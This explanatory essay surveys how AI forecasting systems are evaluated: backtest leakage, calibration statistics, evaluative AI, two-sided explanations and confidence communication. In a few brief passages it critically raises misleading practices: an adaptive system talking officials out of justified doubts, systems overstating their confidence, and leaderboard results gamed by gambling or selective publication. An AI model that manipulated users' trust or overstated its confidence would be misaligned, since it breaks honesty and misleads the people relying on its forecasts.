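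Waiting for outcomes is slow, so developers often run backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before they happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, treat live forecasts as the gold standard and show how backtests leak the answers. For example, someone in 2021 could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest in 2025 includes that question, a system can deduce from the test date that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and at least 10% in another had a similar flaw. Date-limited searches can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only pages from before December 2018, the results still prominently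 featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, notes that papers claiming language models beat superforecasters relied on backtests, while bots still trailed professional forecasters in Metaculus's live tournaments.

After the outcomes come in, a calibration table compares the forecasts with what happened. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts:

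| Forecast probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 5 | −0.4 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 13 | +0.3 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 14 | −0.4 |
| 80% | 50 | 40 | 35 | −1.8 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 19 | 0.0 |

The system's average Brier score is 0.164, which means little without a baseline. Of the 200 events, 86 happened, so someone who answered 43% every time would have scored 0.245, clearly worse than the system. The market price or the forecasts of the official's own staff would be a tougher baseline. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares each forecaster with the median of the crowd on the same question, which also helps adjust for differences in difficulty between questions.

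The calibration table can even make the less useful of two forecasters look better. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. One forecaster gives each of them a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so the second forecaster looks badly calibrated despite being more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, with 0.0085 for the second forecaster and 0.0099 for the first.

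### How many forecasts are enough?

In the 80% row above, only 35 of 50 events happened, or 70%. To see whether this is overconfidence or bad luck, we can compare the gap with its standard error, which is the typical size of the gap if the forecasts are exactly right:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057

The gap is 0.10, or about 1.8 standard errors. A system whose 80% forecasts were perfectly calibrated would miss by at least this much, in either direction, about 11% of the time. That isn't enough to conclude that the system is miscalibrated, especially since the table's four other rows could also have looked bad by chance.

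If 140 of 200 events happen, the rate is still 70%, but with four times as many forecasts the standard error halves to 0.028 and the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. Luck would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times, so the system is almost certainly overconfident at 80%. Smaller errors take many more forecasts to detect. At 80%, it takes about 256 forecasts for a gap of five percentage points to reach two standard errors, and 1,600 for a gap of two points.

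These calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, which they often aren't. Four questions may all depend on the same election, for example. If the 200 forecasts fall into 50 groups of four, and the outcomes within each group always match, they provide no more evidence than 50 forecasts, and the gap is again 1.8 standard errors.

Comparing two forecasters also takes many questions. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) imagines one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is always off by 10 percentage points. When the true probabilities are around 50%, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won a university department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 in average Brier score over 64 matches, and concludes that this was probably luck,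 because a convincing margin would have been more than 0.02.

A close ranking can also change with the sample. Spiegelhalter compared eight methods for predicting who survived the *Titanic*. The best, a simple decision tree, scored 0.139 (lower is better), while giving everyone the average survival rate of 39% scored 0.232. All eight methods beat that baseline. But when he repeatedly drew new samples from the test passengers, the tree came first only 63% of the time. The evidence that the methods worked was therefore much stronger than the evidence that the tree was the best of them.

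### Objections to relying on records

Some outcomes are decades away. The forecast that colds will halve by 2040 can't be scored until then, and no current AI system has a record over such a long period. In *Design sketches* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests testing methods on historical cases, checking forecasts for consistency and comparing them with expert judgement. It admits that none of this fully shows whether a long-range scenario is accurate or just a coherent story. It also suggests using the parts that resolve early as evidence about the rest. For instance, a funder could score forecasts about whether large trials of cold-preventing sprays begin by 2029.

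Defenders of records can reply that nobody has tested the reasons behind a 2040 forecast either. That's a fair warning against trusting the reasons too much, but it doesn't help an official who has to decide how high to build a sea wall and may have little besides those reasons to rely on.

People facing a single high-stakes decision may also object that an average over hundreds of other questions means little to them. This objection seems weak as it stands, because even a patient who will have an operation only once has good reason to choose the surgeon whose patients usually recover.

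A better version of the objection is that average scores are a poor measure of how well a system forecasts rare disasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 questions about roughly even chances and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A system that forecasts the rare events perfectly but has no insight into the others scores about 0.125 (lower is better). A system that has no insight into the rare events but improves its score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10, so it ranks higher. Someone worried about disasters would probably want the first system.

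A separate record for rare events takes a long time to build. Suppose a system gives 100 possible disasters a 1% chance each, when the true chance is 2%. There is a 40% chance that at most one will happen, which is what a reader would expect if the system were right. The error matters because a 2% risk can easily justify a precaution that a 1% risk would not.

The official's question may also be unlike the ones in the record. In one early count of ForecastBench's questions, 3,220 of 6,402 came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A system could do very well on those and still be bad at forecasting coalition talks.

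One reply is to publish scores by topic, and Forethought suggests that systems warn users when a question falls in an area where their record is weaker. Regulators do something similar when they approve a drug for some diseases but not others. But scoring by topic leaves fewer forecasts for each score. If 200 forecasts at 80% are split evenly among eight topics, each topic has 25, and a ten-point gap between the forecast probability and the observed frequency is only 1.25 standard errors.

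Sometimes people need an explanation to notice that a model predicts something other than what their decision depends on. One accurate model of deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other people, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the extra care kept more of them alive. The model was right about who would die under the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. Critics of explainability say the answer is to test a system for the exact decision it will inform. But someone first has to realise that predicting deaths and choosing whom to send home are different tasks, and seeing that the model linked asthma to lower risk is a good way to notice this.

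Selective publication is a more practical problem. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, and Alexander believes him. Someone making fair bets without any skill would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this, so luck is an unlikely explanation for any one trader picked in advance. But Kalshi has many customers, and those who lost money have less reason to talk about it.

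The same thing can happen on public leaderboards. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* pointed out that, with enough evaluations, some system will beat the human score by chance. If 20 systems each have a 5% chance of a lucky pass, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A system can also score well by gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that, in 2023, treats one result of the next US presidential election as certain and bases all its other political forecasts on it. Such a system will look brilliant half the time. The remedy is to register every system and question beforehand, and to judge the winner on new questions that don't depend on the same election.

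Finally, developers replace their models often, and may advertise a new version with an old version's record. The new version may behave quite differently from the old one, whereas a human forecaster is the same person from year to year. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a September 2026 review, defines accountability as being able to trace each decision to a specific model version. A forecasting record should likewise include the model version behind each forecast, along with any changes to the search tools and instructions around the model, since these can also change the forecasts.

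Restarting the record with every release would leave most systems without a useful one. Running the new version on the old questions doesn't solve this, because its training data may include the answers. Running both versions on the same live questions for a while is better, and it can work fairly quickly. By MacKay's formula, if the two versions' forecasts typically differ by five percentage points, luck typically shifts the difference between their average Brier scores over 100 questions by no more than about 0.005. If the new version scores worse by 0.01 or more, it has probably declined. When the forecasts differ by 20 points, the same test needs 1,600 questions, and by then the developer may well have released another model.

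## The case for supporting the decision-maker's own judgement

An official who reads a rationale or checks a scored record is trying to decide whether to believe the system. Some researchers think this is the wrong task, because the official needs to know whether the central bank will cut rates. They think the system should set out the evidence on each possible outcome and help the official weigh it, instead of picking an answer and defending it.

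### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. Prudence will do the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

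Miller thinks most explainable AI is like Bluster, and calls the alternative "evaluative AI". Here is how the two approaches might handle the rate cut:

| Step | Recommend and explain | Evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| The system starts with | A 70% forecast of a cut | The outcomes worth considering |
| It then provides | Reasons to expect a cut | Evidence for and against whichever outcome the official picks |
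| The official judges | Whether the system's reasoning is sound | Which outcome is more likely |
| If the official disagrees | Little further help | Evidence on the outcome they prefer |

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It starts with seven possible diagnoses and highlights the three most likely. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then see the evidence for and against melanoma. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind.

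Evidence against an option may be the most useful kind to give a decision-maker. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. Systems that recommend an option and explain why usually don't provide evidence against it.

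Miller doesn't want evaluative AI everywhere. He thinks it suits important decisions that people make infrequently, have time for and must answer for.

A probability forecast is less dogmatic than Bluster, since a 70% chance of a cut leaves 30% for other outcomes. Miller suggests that a system might withhold its probabilities so that people don't fixate on the likeliest option. But if the system forecasts better than the official does, the probabilities may be its most valuable output. One compromise is to show them to the official only after he or she has worked through the evidence.

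### Testing evidence without a recommendation

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of evaluative AI around a measure called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the starting odds gives the logarithm of the final odds.

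Suppose the odds of a rate cut start even. Inflation has fallen, which is four times as likely if a cut is coming, so its weight is +1.39 (using natural logarithms). The bank's governor has given a cautious speech, which is twice as likely if no cut is coming, so its weight is −0.69. The total is about 0.69, which means odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 67%. An official who knows that the governor gives the same speech every spring can ignore the speech and arrive at 80%.

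Adding up the evidence overstates the case if the items overlap, just as adding up advisers' opinions does if they have all read the same report. For example, a system might list both lower inflation and the cheaper petrol that caused it.

Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a model's prediction and the evidence on it. A second group saw that evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three price levels, without the prediction. The model was wrong about half of the houses.

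| | Prediction with its evidence | Same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Underreliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

(For people who never saw the prediction, overreliance and underreliance are based on whether their answer matched it.)

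People who saw the evidence on all three prices did best and took no longer. But the Brier score here compares people's confidence in their chosen answer with whether that answer was right, so someone who always reported 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than any group's average.

The result also depends on how often the model was wrong. Showing the evidence on all three prices instead of the prediction reduced overreliance by 21 percentage points and raised underreliance by 7. If those rates stayed the same with a better model, showing the prediction would lead to more correct answers once the model's accuracy exceeded about 76%. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects the model's wrong price can still pick the other wrong one.

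People can follow misleading evidence just as they can follow a wrong recommendation. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. In a follow-up study, everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices chose medium, but the right answer was high.

A later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), was less encouraging. In it, 290 people looked at sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present, some of them with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were not significantly more accurate than those who got only a recommendation, and they took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9.

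Benk and Miller found that AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they said a theme was present. People who saw only evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people with no AI. Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and worry that it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. But people without AI were very reluctant to say a theme was present. Their threshold was about 1.16, where zero means no leaning either way, and recommendations lowered it by 0.19 to 0.34. This moved people closer to neutral, which could be an improvement if missing a theme is as bad as imagining one.

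Miller also worries that people who ignore explanations will ignore evidence too. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which 64% of the 208 participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. That's reassuring, but two documents are much easier to read than the 212 sources behind the forecast about colds.

### Making people think first

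Cognitive forcing keeps the recommendation but interrupts people so that they think about the question before accepting it. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with AI advice. People had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

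The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and explanation immediately, but people still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

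Miller objects that a system with cognitive forcing is still Bluster, because it only adds a pause before the answer and doesn't help people evaluate the other options.

Having officials make their own estimates before they see the AI's seems the most natural version of this approach for forecasting, because an organisation can record those estimates and score them later. But the evidence that this protects people from bad advice is mixed. It backfired in Spillner and colleagues' study, and Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who answered first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

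Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people 20 questions each about meals for managing diabetes. People answered each question alone, then again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six decision aids. Committing to an answer first gave them little protection against bad advice, which they followed about as readily as good advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer corrected it in 200 of 481 cases (42%).

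Two of the aids required extra thought. In one, people rated their own confidence and guessed the AI's. In the other, they considered AI-generated questions about the suggestion. Neither significantly improved accuracy, and people found both harder to use and less useful than a plain written explanation. With only 18 people per aid, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Chen and colleagues also give conflicting accounts of whether the questions helped people tell good suggestions from bad ones. Trust sometimes fell for a good reason, such as when a participant noticed that the AI kept reporting pizza on a plate that had none.

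### Arguments for and against the same answer

A system can also recommend an answer and present the case against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on people who mostly couldn't check the answers themselves. Officials who receive a forecast are usually in the same position.

They recruited high-school graduates and gave each of them eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an AI's answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants had to judge whether each answer was correct, and earned 25 cents when they judged correctly. Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

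- The answer alone.
- The answer with the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generated while working on the problem (and may not reflect how it really reached the answer).
- The answer with a summary of that trace.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation, written afterwards, of why it was correct.
- The answer with a two-sided explanation, also written afterwards, of why it might be correct and why it might be wrong.

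Their main measure, "false trust", is the share of wrong answers among all the answers that people judged correct.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
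| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

People who saw two-sided explanations accepted the fewest wrong answers and had the lowest false trust. Summaries also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though the effect was smaller, and reasoning traces produced just as many correct judgements overall. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation, even though Palod and colleagues warn that traces and one-sided explanations create it.

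The differences could also be due to chance. People in each condition judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-percentage-point gap between two-sided explanations and no explanation is only about one standard error. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

Even if the differences are real, two-sided explanations may not be best for a more accurate system. People shown two-sided explanations accepted wrong answers 11 percentage points less often than people shown one-sided ones, but they also accepted right answers 6 points less often. At those rates, one-sided explanations would produce more correct judgements if the AI were right more than about 64% of the time.

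Two-sided explanations also seemed to help some people more than others. Among people who thought they might be able to solve a problem given more time, 64% of judgements were correct with a two-sided explanation and 47% with the answer alone. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with a two-sided explanation and 80% with the answer alone. This second group was small, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that a ministry's own specialists might do better without two-sided explanations.

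People's own ratings were a poor guide. A different model wrote the one-sided explanation after the answer was fixed, yet people said 83% of the time that this explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 72% for the two-sided explanation and 57% for the trace.

### False balance

A language model can write a case against almost anything, including a correct answer. In one example from Palod and colleagues, the AI had solved a calculus problem correctly. The case against its answer mostly listed mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without identifying any in the solution. The equivalent objection to a forecast would be that the central bank might surprise the markets, which is true before every meeting.

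Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, give better evidence on whether such arguments affect people. They collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible various answers to everyday questions were, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was the bedroom. The AI's argument against this was that many people share their bedrooms. These are the average ratings for two sets of questions:

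| Answer | No arguments | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations, correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General knowledge, correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General knowledge, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for and against an answer made correct answers seem much less plausible but had little effect on wrong ones. For social situations, the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 0.97. One-sided arguments also narrowed the gap, and even arguments in favour of correct answers lowered their ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that people may start to doubt something obvious when someone argues for it. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of the change.

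If forecasts work the same way, two-sided arguments would harm accuracy most when the evidence strongly favours one side. Suppose an event has a 95% chance of happening, but an official reads two equally long arguments and settles on 70%. The official's expected Brier score worsens from about 0.05 to 0.11. One remedy is to show how much each argument should count, as weights of evidence do, and to allow the case against a near-certain event to be very short.

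### Matching the explanation to the person's trust

People may need different arguments at different times. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that gives reasons for its recommendation when a person's trust is low and reasons to doubt it when trust is high.

Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision, and found out whether each answer was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

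Trust clearly affected how much the doctors relied on the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. This is much higher than the 0.25 in Spillner and colleagues' study, partly because Srinivasan and Thomason compared the average for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation between individuals.

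Showing a supporting explanation when trust was 4 or lower reduced underreliance in those moments by 13–31%. Showing a counter-argument when trust was above 8 reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Both also made final decisions more accurate. Giving the same explanations every time worked less well and sometimes did harm. For example, doctors who always saw supporting explanations diagnosed less accurately than doctors who never saw them.

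Making people wait 10 seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, showing a 10-second message that the AI was "thinking", when it was doing no extra thinking, didn't help.

The approach also worked with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B. When people's trust was low or high, they made the right decision 68% of the time with the adaptive explanations and 58% without them.

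This would be harder to use in forecasting. Participants learned the right answer within seconds and could adjust their trust accordingly, whereas an official may wait months for an outcome. The system also needs an estimate of how much the person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from each person's past interactions with the AI, but even their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported. Asking people how much they trust the system after every forecast would soon annoy them.

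A system that argues for its forecast whenever an official has doubts could also manipulate them, talking them out of doubts that were justified. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling people that the system is tracking their trust. They also suggest comparing trust with how well the system performs, since high trust is no problem if the system is much more accurate than the person. A forecasting system with scores for each topic could make this comparison and show counter-arguments when an official trusts it more than its record on that topic justifies.

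## Does a stated confidence lead people to rely on the right forecasts?

Some users want reasons for a forecast, some trust the system's track record, and some want support for their own judgement, but all of them want the system to report its confidence honestly. Whether this helps depends on how they use the reported confidence.

Most experiments on this use an AI that picks an answer and states how likely the answer is to be right. A yes/no forecast is much the same, because a 70% chance of a rate cut amounts to answering "cut" with 70% confidence. (How solid the basis for the 70% is, which Friedman and Zeckhauser studied, is a separate matter.)

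### How a confidence score sorts advice

People can use a good confidence score to decide which advice to follow and which to check. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions. It gets 54 of the 60 easier ones right (90%) and 24 of the 40 harder ones (60%). An official would get 70% of each kind right alone, and follows the AI whenever its stated confidence is above 70%.

| Confidence the AI states | What the official does | Correct decisions |
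|---|---|---|
| 90% on the easier questions, 60% on the harder ones | Follows the AI on the easier ones only | 82 |
| 78% on every question | Always follows the AI | 78 |
| 90% on the easier questions, 75% on the harder ones | Always follows the AI | 78 |
| 65% on the easier questions, 50% on the harder ones | Never follows the AI | 70 |

In the second row, the AI is perfectly calibrated but gives every forecast the same score, so the official can't use the scores to decide which forecasts to rely on. In the third, it is overconfident on the harder questions, so the official can't tell from its scores when they would do better alone. In the last, it is underconfident, and the official rejects a lot of good advice.

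The official also needs an alternative that is more accurate than the AI on the harder questions. If they would get only half of those questions right, using the scores in the first row leads to 74 correct decisions, fewer than always following the AI would.

Researchers often measure sorting with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AI in the first row gets 0.71.

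### When the score is wrong

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They answered each puzzle alone, saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time.

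On eight puzzles the AI's confidence label matched its answer, meaning that the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence, and on the other five its confidence was medium. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched and by 2 points when it didn't.

Fregosi and colleagues also compared how often people made a mistake with how often they avoided it. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the mistake was more common.

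| AI's answer | Mistake | High confidence | Medium | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Giving up a right answer | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Right | Sticking with a wrong answer | 0.53 | 1.44 | 5.96 |

The AI's overconfidence made people more likely to give up a right answer, but its underconfidence did more damage. When the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started out wrong usually stayed wrong. This hurts someone who is right a quarter of the time, because even a doubtful suggestion may be better than their own answer.

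The difference between 20 points and 2 probably overstates what better calibration could achieve. Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels knowing which answers were right, and a real system that could tell its answer was wrong would give a different one. Their definition of calibration is also unusual. If a system states 40% confidence in some answers and 40% of them are right, it is well calibrated in the normal sense, but here each of those right answers would count as miscalibrated. So the experiment tests the effect of labels that sort right answers from wrong ones, and it shows that people follow the label whether or not it is accurate. The matched and mismatched labels also went with different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

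### Do people notice?

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a more realistic error. They asked 126 people to say whether photos came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People without AI got about 65% right. The AI got 70% right in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photos without learning the answers, filled in a survey and then did 30 more.

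Most participants with a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. When the survey asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during the practice round.

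| | AI states 60% | AI states 70% | AI states 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the AI's answer, no help | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy, no help (points) | 6.5 | 11.9 | 7.2 |
| Switching to the AI's answer, with help | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, with help (points) | 7.0 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

With calibrated scores and no help, people's accuracy rose by about 12 points. If they started at 65%, they ended at about 77%, which is better than the AI alone. When the scores were ten points too high or too low, the gain was around two-fifths smaller. Overconfidence led people to adopt more of the AI's wrong answers, and underconfidence led them to reject more of its right ones.

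The help made people better informed but not significantly more accurate. About three-quarters now described their AI's confidence correctly, a modest result given that they had been told the answer. People with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong answers than before, but they also rejected more right ones. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were just as accurate as those the other groups received.

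The sensible response would have been to subtract ten points from every score and keep using the scores. People don't seem to do this, so the developer should make the correction before showing them the number. Officials are also unlikely to discover the error themselves. At a stated 80%, a ten-point gap reaches two standard errors only after about 64 outcomes, so even perfect feedback on ten photos couldn't have revealed it.

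### Words or numbers

Language models mostly write prose, so they often express confidence in words. This is risky because Tetlock's complaint that "a distinct possibility" is too vague also applies to simpler words. According to *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, psychologists have found that "maybe" can mean anything from 22% to 89%.

The best-known example is the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *Value of precision* that military planners privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance". The report's author thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

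Official definitions don't help readers who don't know them. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on phrases that express probability. Their answers varied most for "realistic possibility", even though the British government defines it as 40–50%. When asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely, people split almost evenly.

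Better definitions of probability phrases help somewhat. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) based the numerical range for each phrase on evidence of how people understand it, and found that these ranges worked better than those used by the UN's climate panel.

Fregosi and colleagues preferred labels to percentages, partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. But that disagreement is a reason to show the percentage, because the studies differed over which label to give 75%.

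Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. First-person hedges in the AI's answers, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less likely to follow wrong answers and more accurate overall.

Such hedges help people decide which answers to rely on only if they appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with how confident their explanations made people in the answers. The internal confidence came from the probabilities a model assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants each judged how likely the model was to be right on 40 questions.

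| Model | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models had useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached readers. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to estimate what would happen if models always chose their words this way. In these cases, readers' judgements were better calibrated, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

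However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most people knew little about the subjects, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. An official with no better source of information is in a similar position, but a ministry with its own specialists, or time to investigate, could make better use of a warning that a forecast is doubtful.

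### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found that stating uncertainty about a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source, although officials and companies often worry that people will stop listening if they admit to being unsure. The paper reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on topics such as immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, and their trust fell mostly when it was stated in words rather than numbers.

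Those were facts about the present, but a study of weather forecasts found a similar result. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, asked people to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. People who saw the forecast's uncertainty made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only a predicted temperature. Advice on whether to treat the roads didn't help by itself, but people who got both did best.

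Li and colleagues' first experiment is also evidence against the worry. On a seven-point scale, people's trust in the AI's answers averaged 5.0 when it stated 60% confidence and 5.2 when it stated 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the stated confidence did change how often they switched to the AI's answer. This is another large change in reliance that a survey about trust would have missed.

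Sellers of forecasts may still have a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study rated advice as more useful when the AI expressed high confidence (2.48 out of 4) than when it expressed low confidence (1.87). Whether the confidence matched the answer made much less difference to the ratings (2.21 against 2.09). A buyer who chooses between two systems after a short trial may well pick the overconfident one.

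### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but their average accuracy was 79%. This 9-point gap is about as large as the one that was so harmful in the photo experiment.

The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they guessed a person's age at death and gave the chance that the guess was close. When "close" meant within a year, they stated a 34% chance on average, but the true chance was 10%. Models trained to reason at length did better on the test as a whole, stating 53.5% when the true chance was 54.2%.

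Ordinary training encourages overconfidence. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a lucky guess is worth as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also have the model state its confidence, and subtract a Brier penalty:

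reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer at 70% confidence earns 0.91, and a wrong one earns −0.49. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward works out as:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

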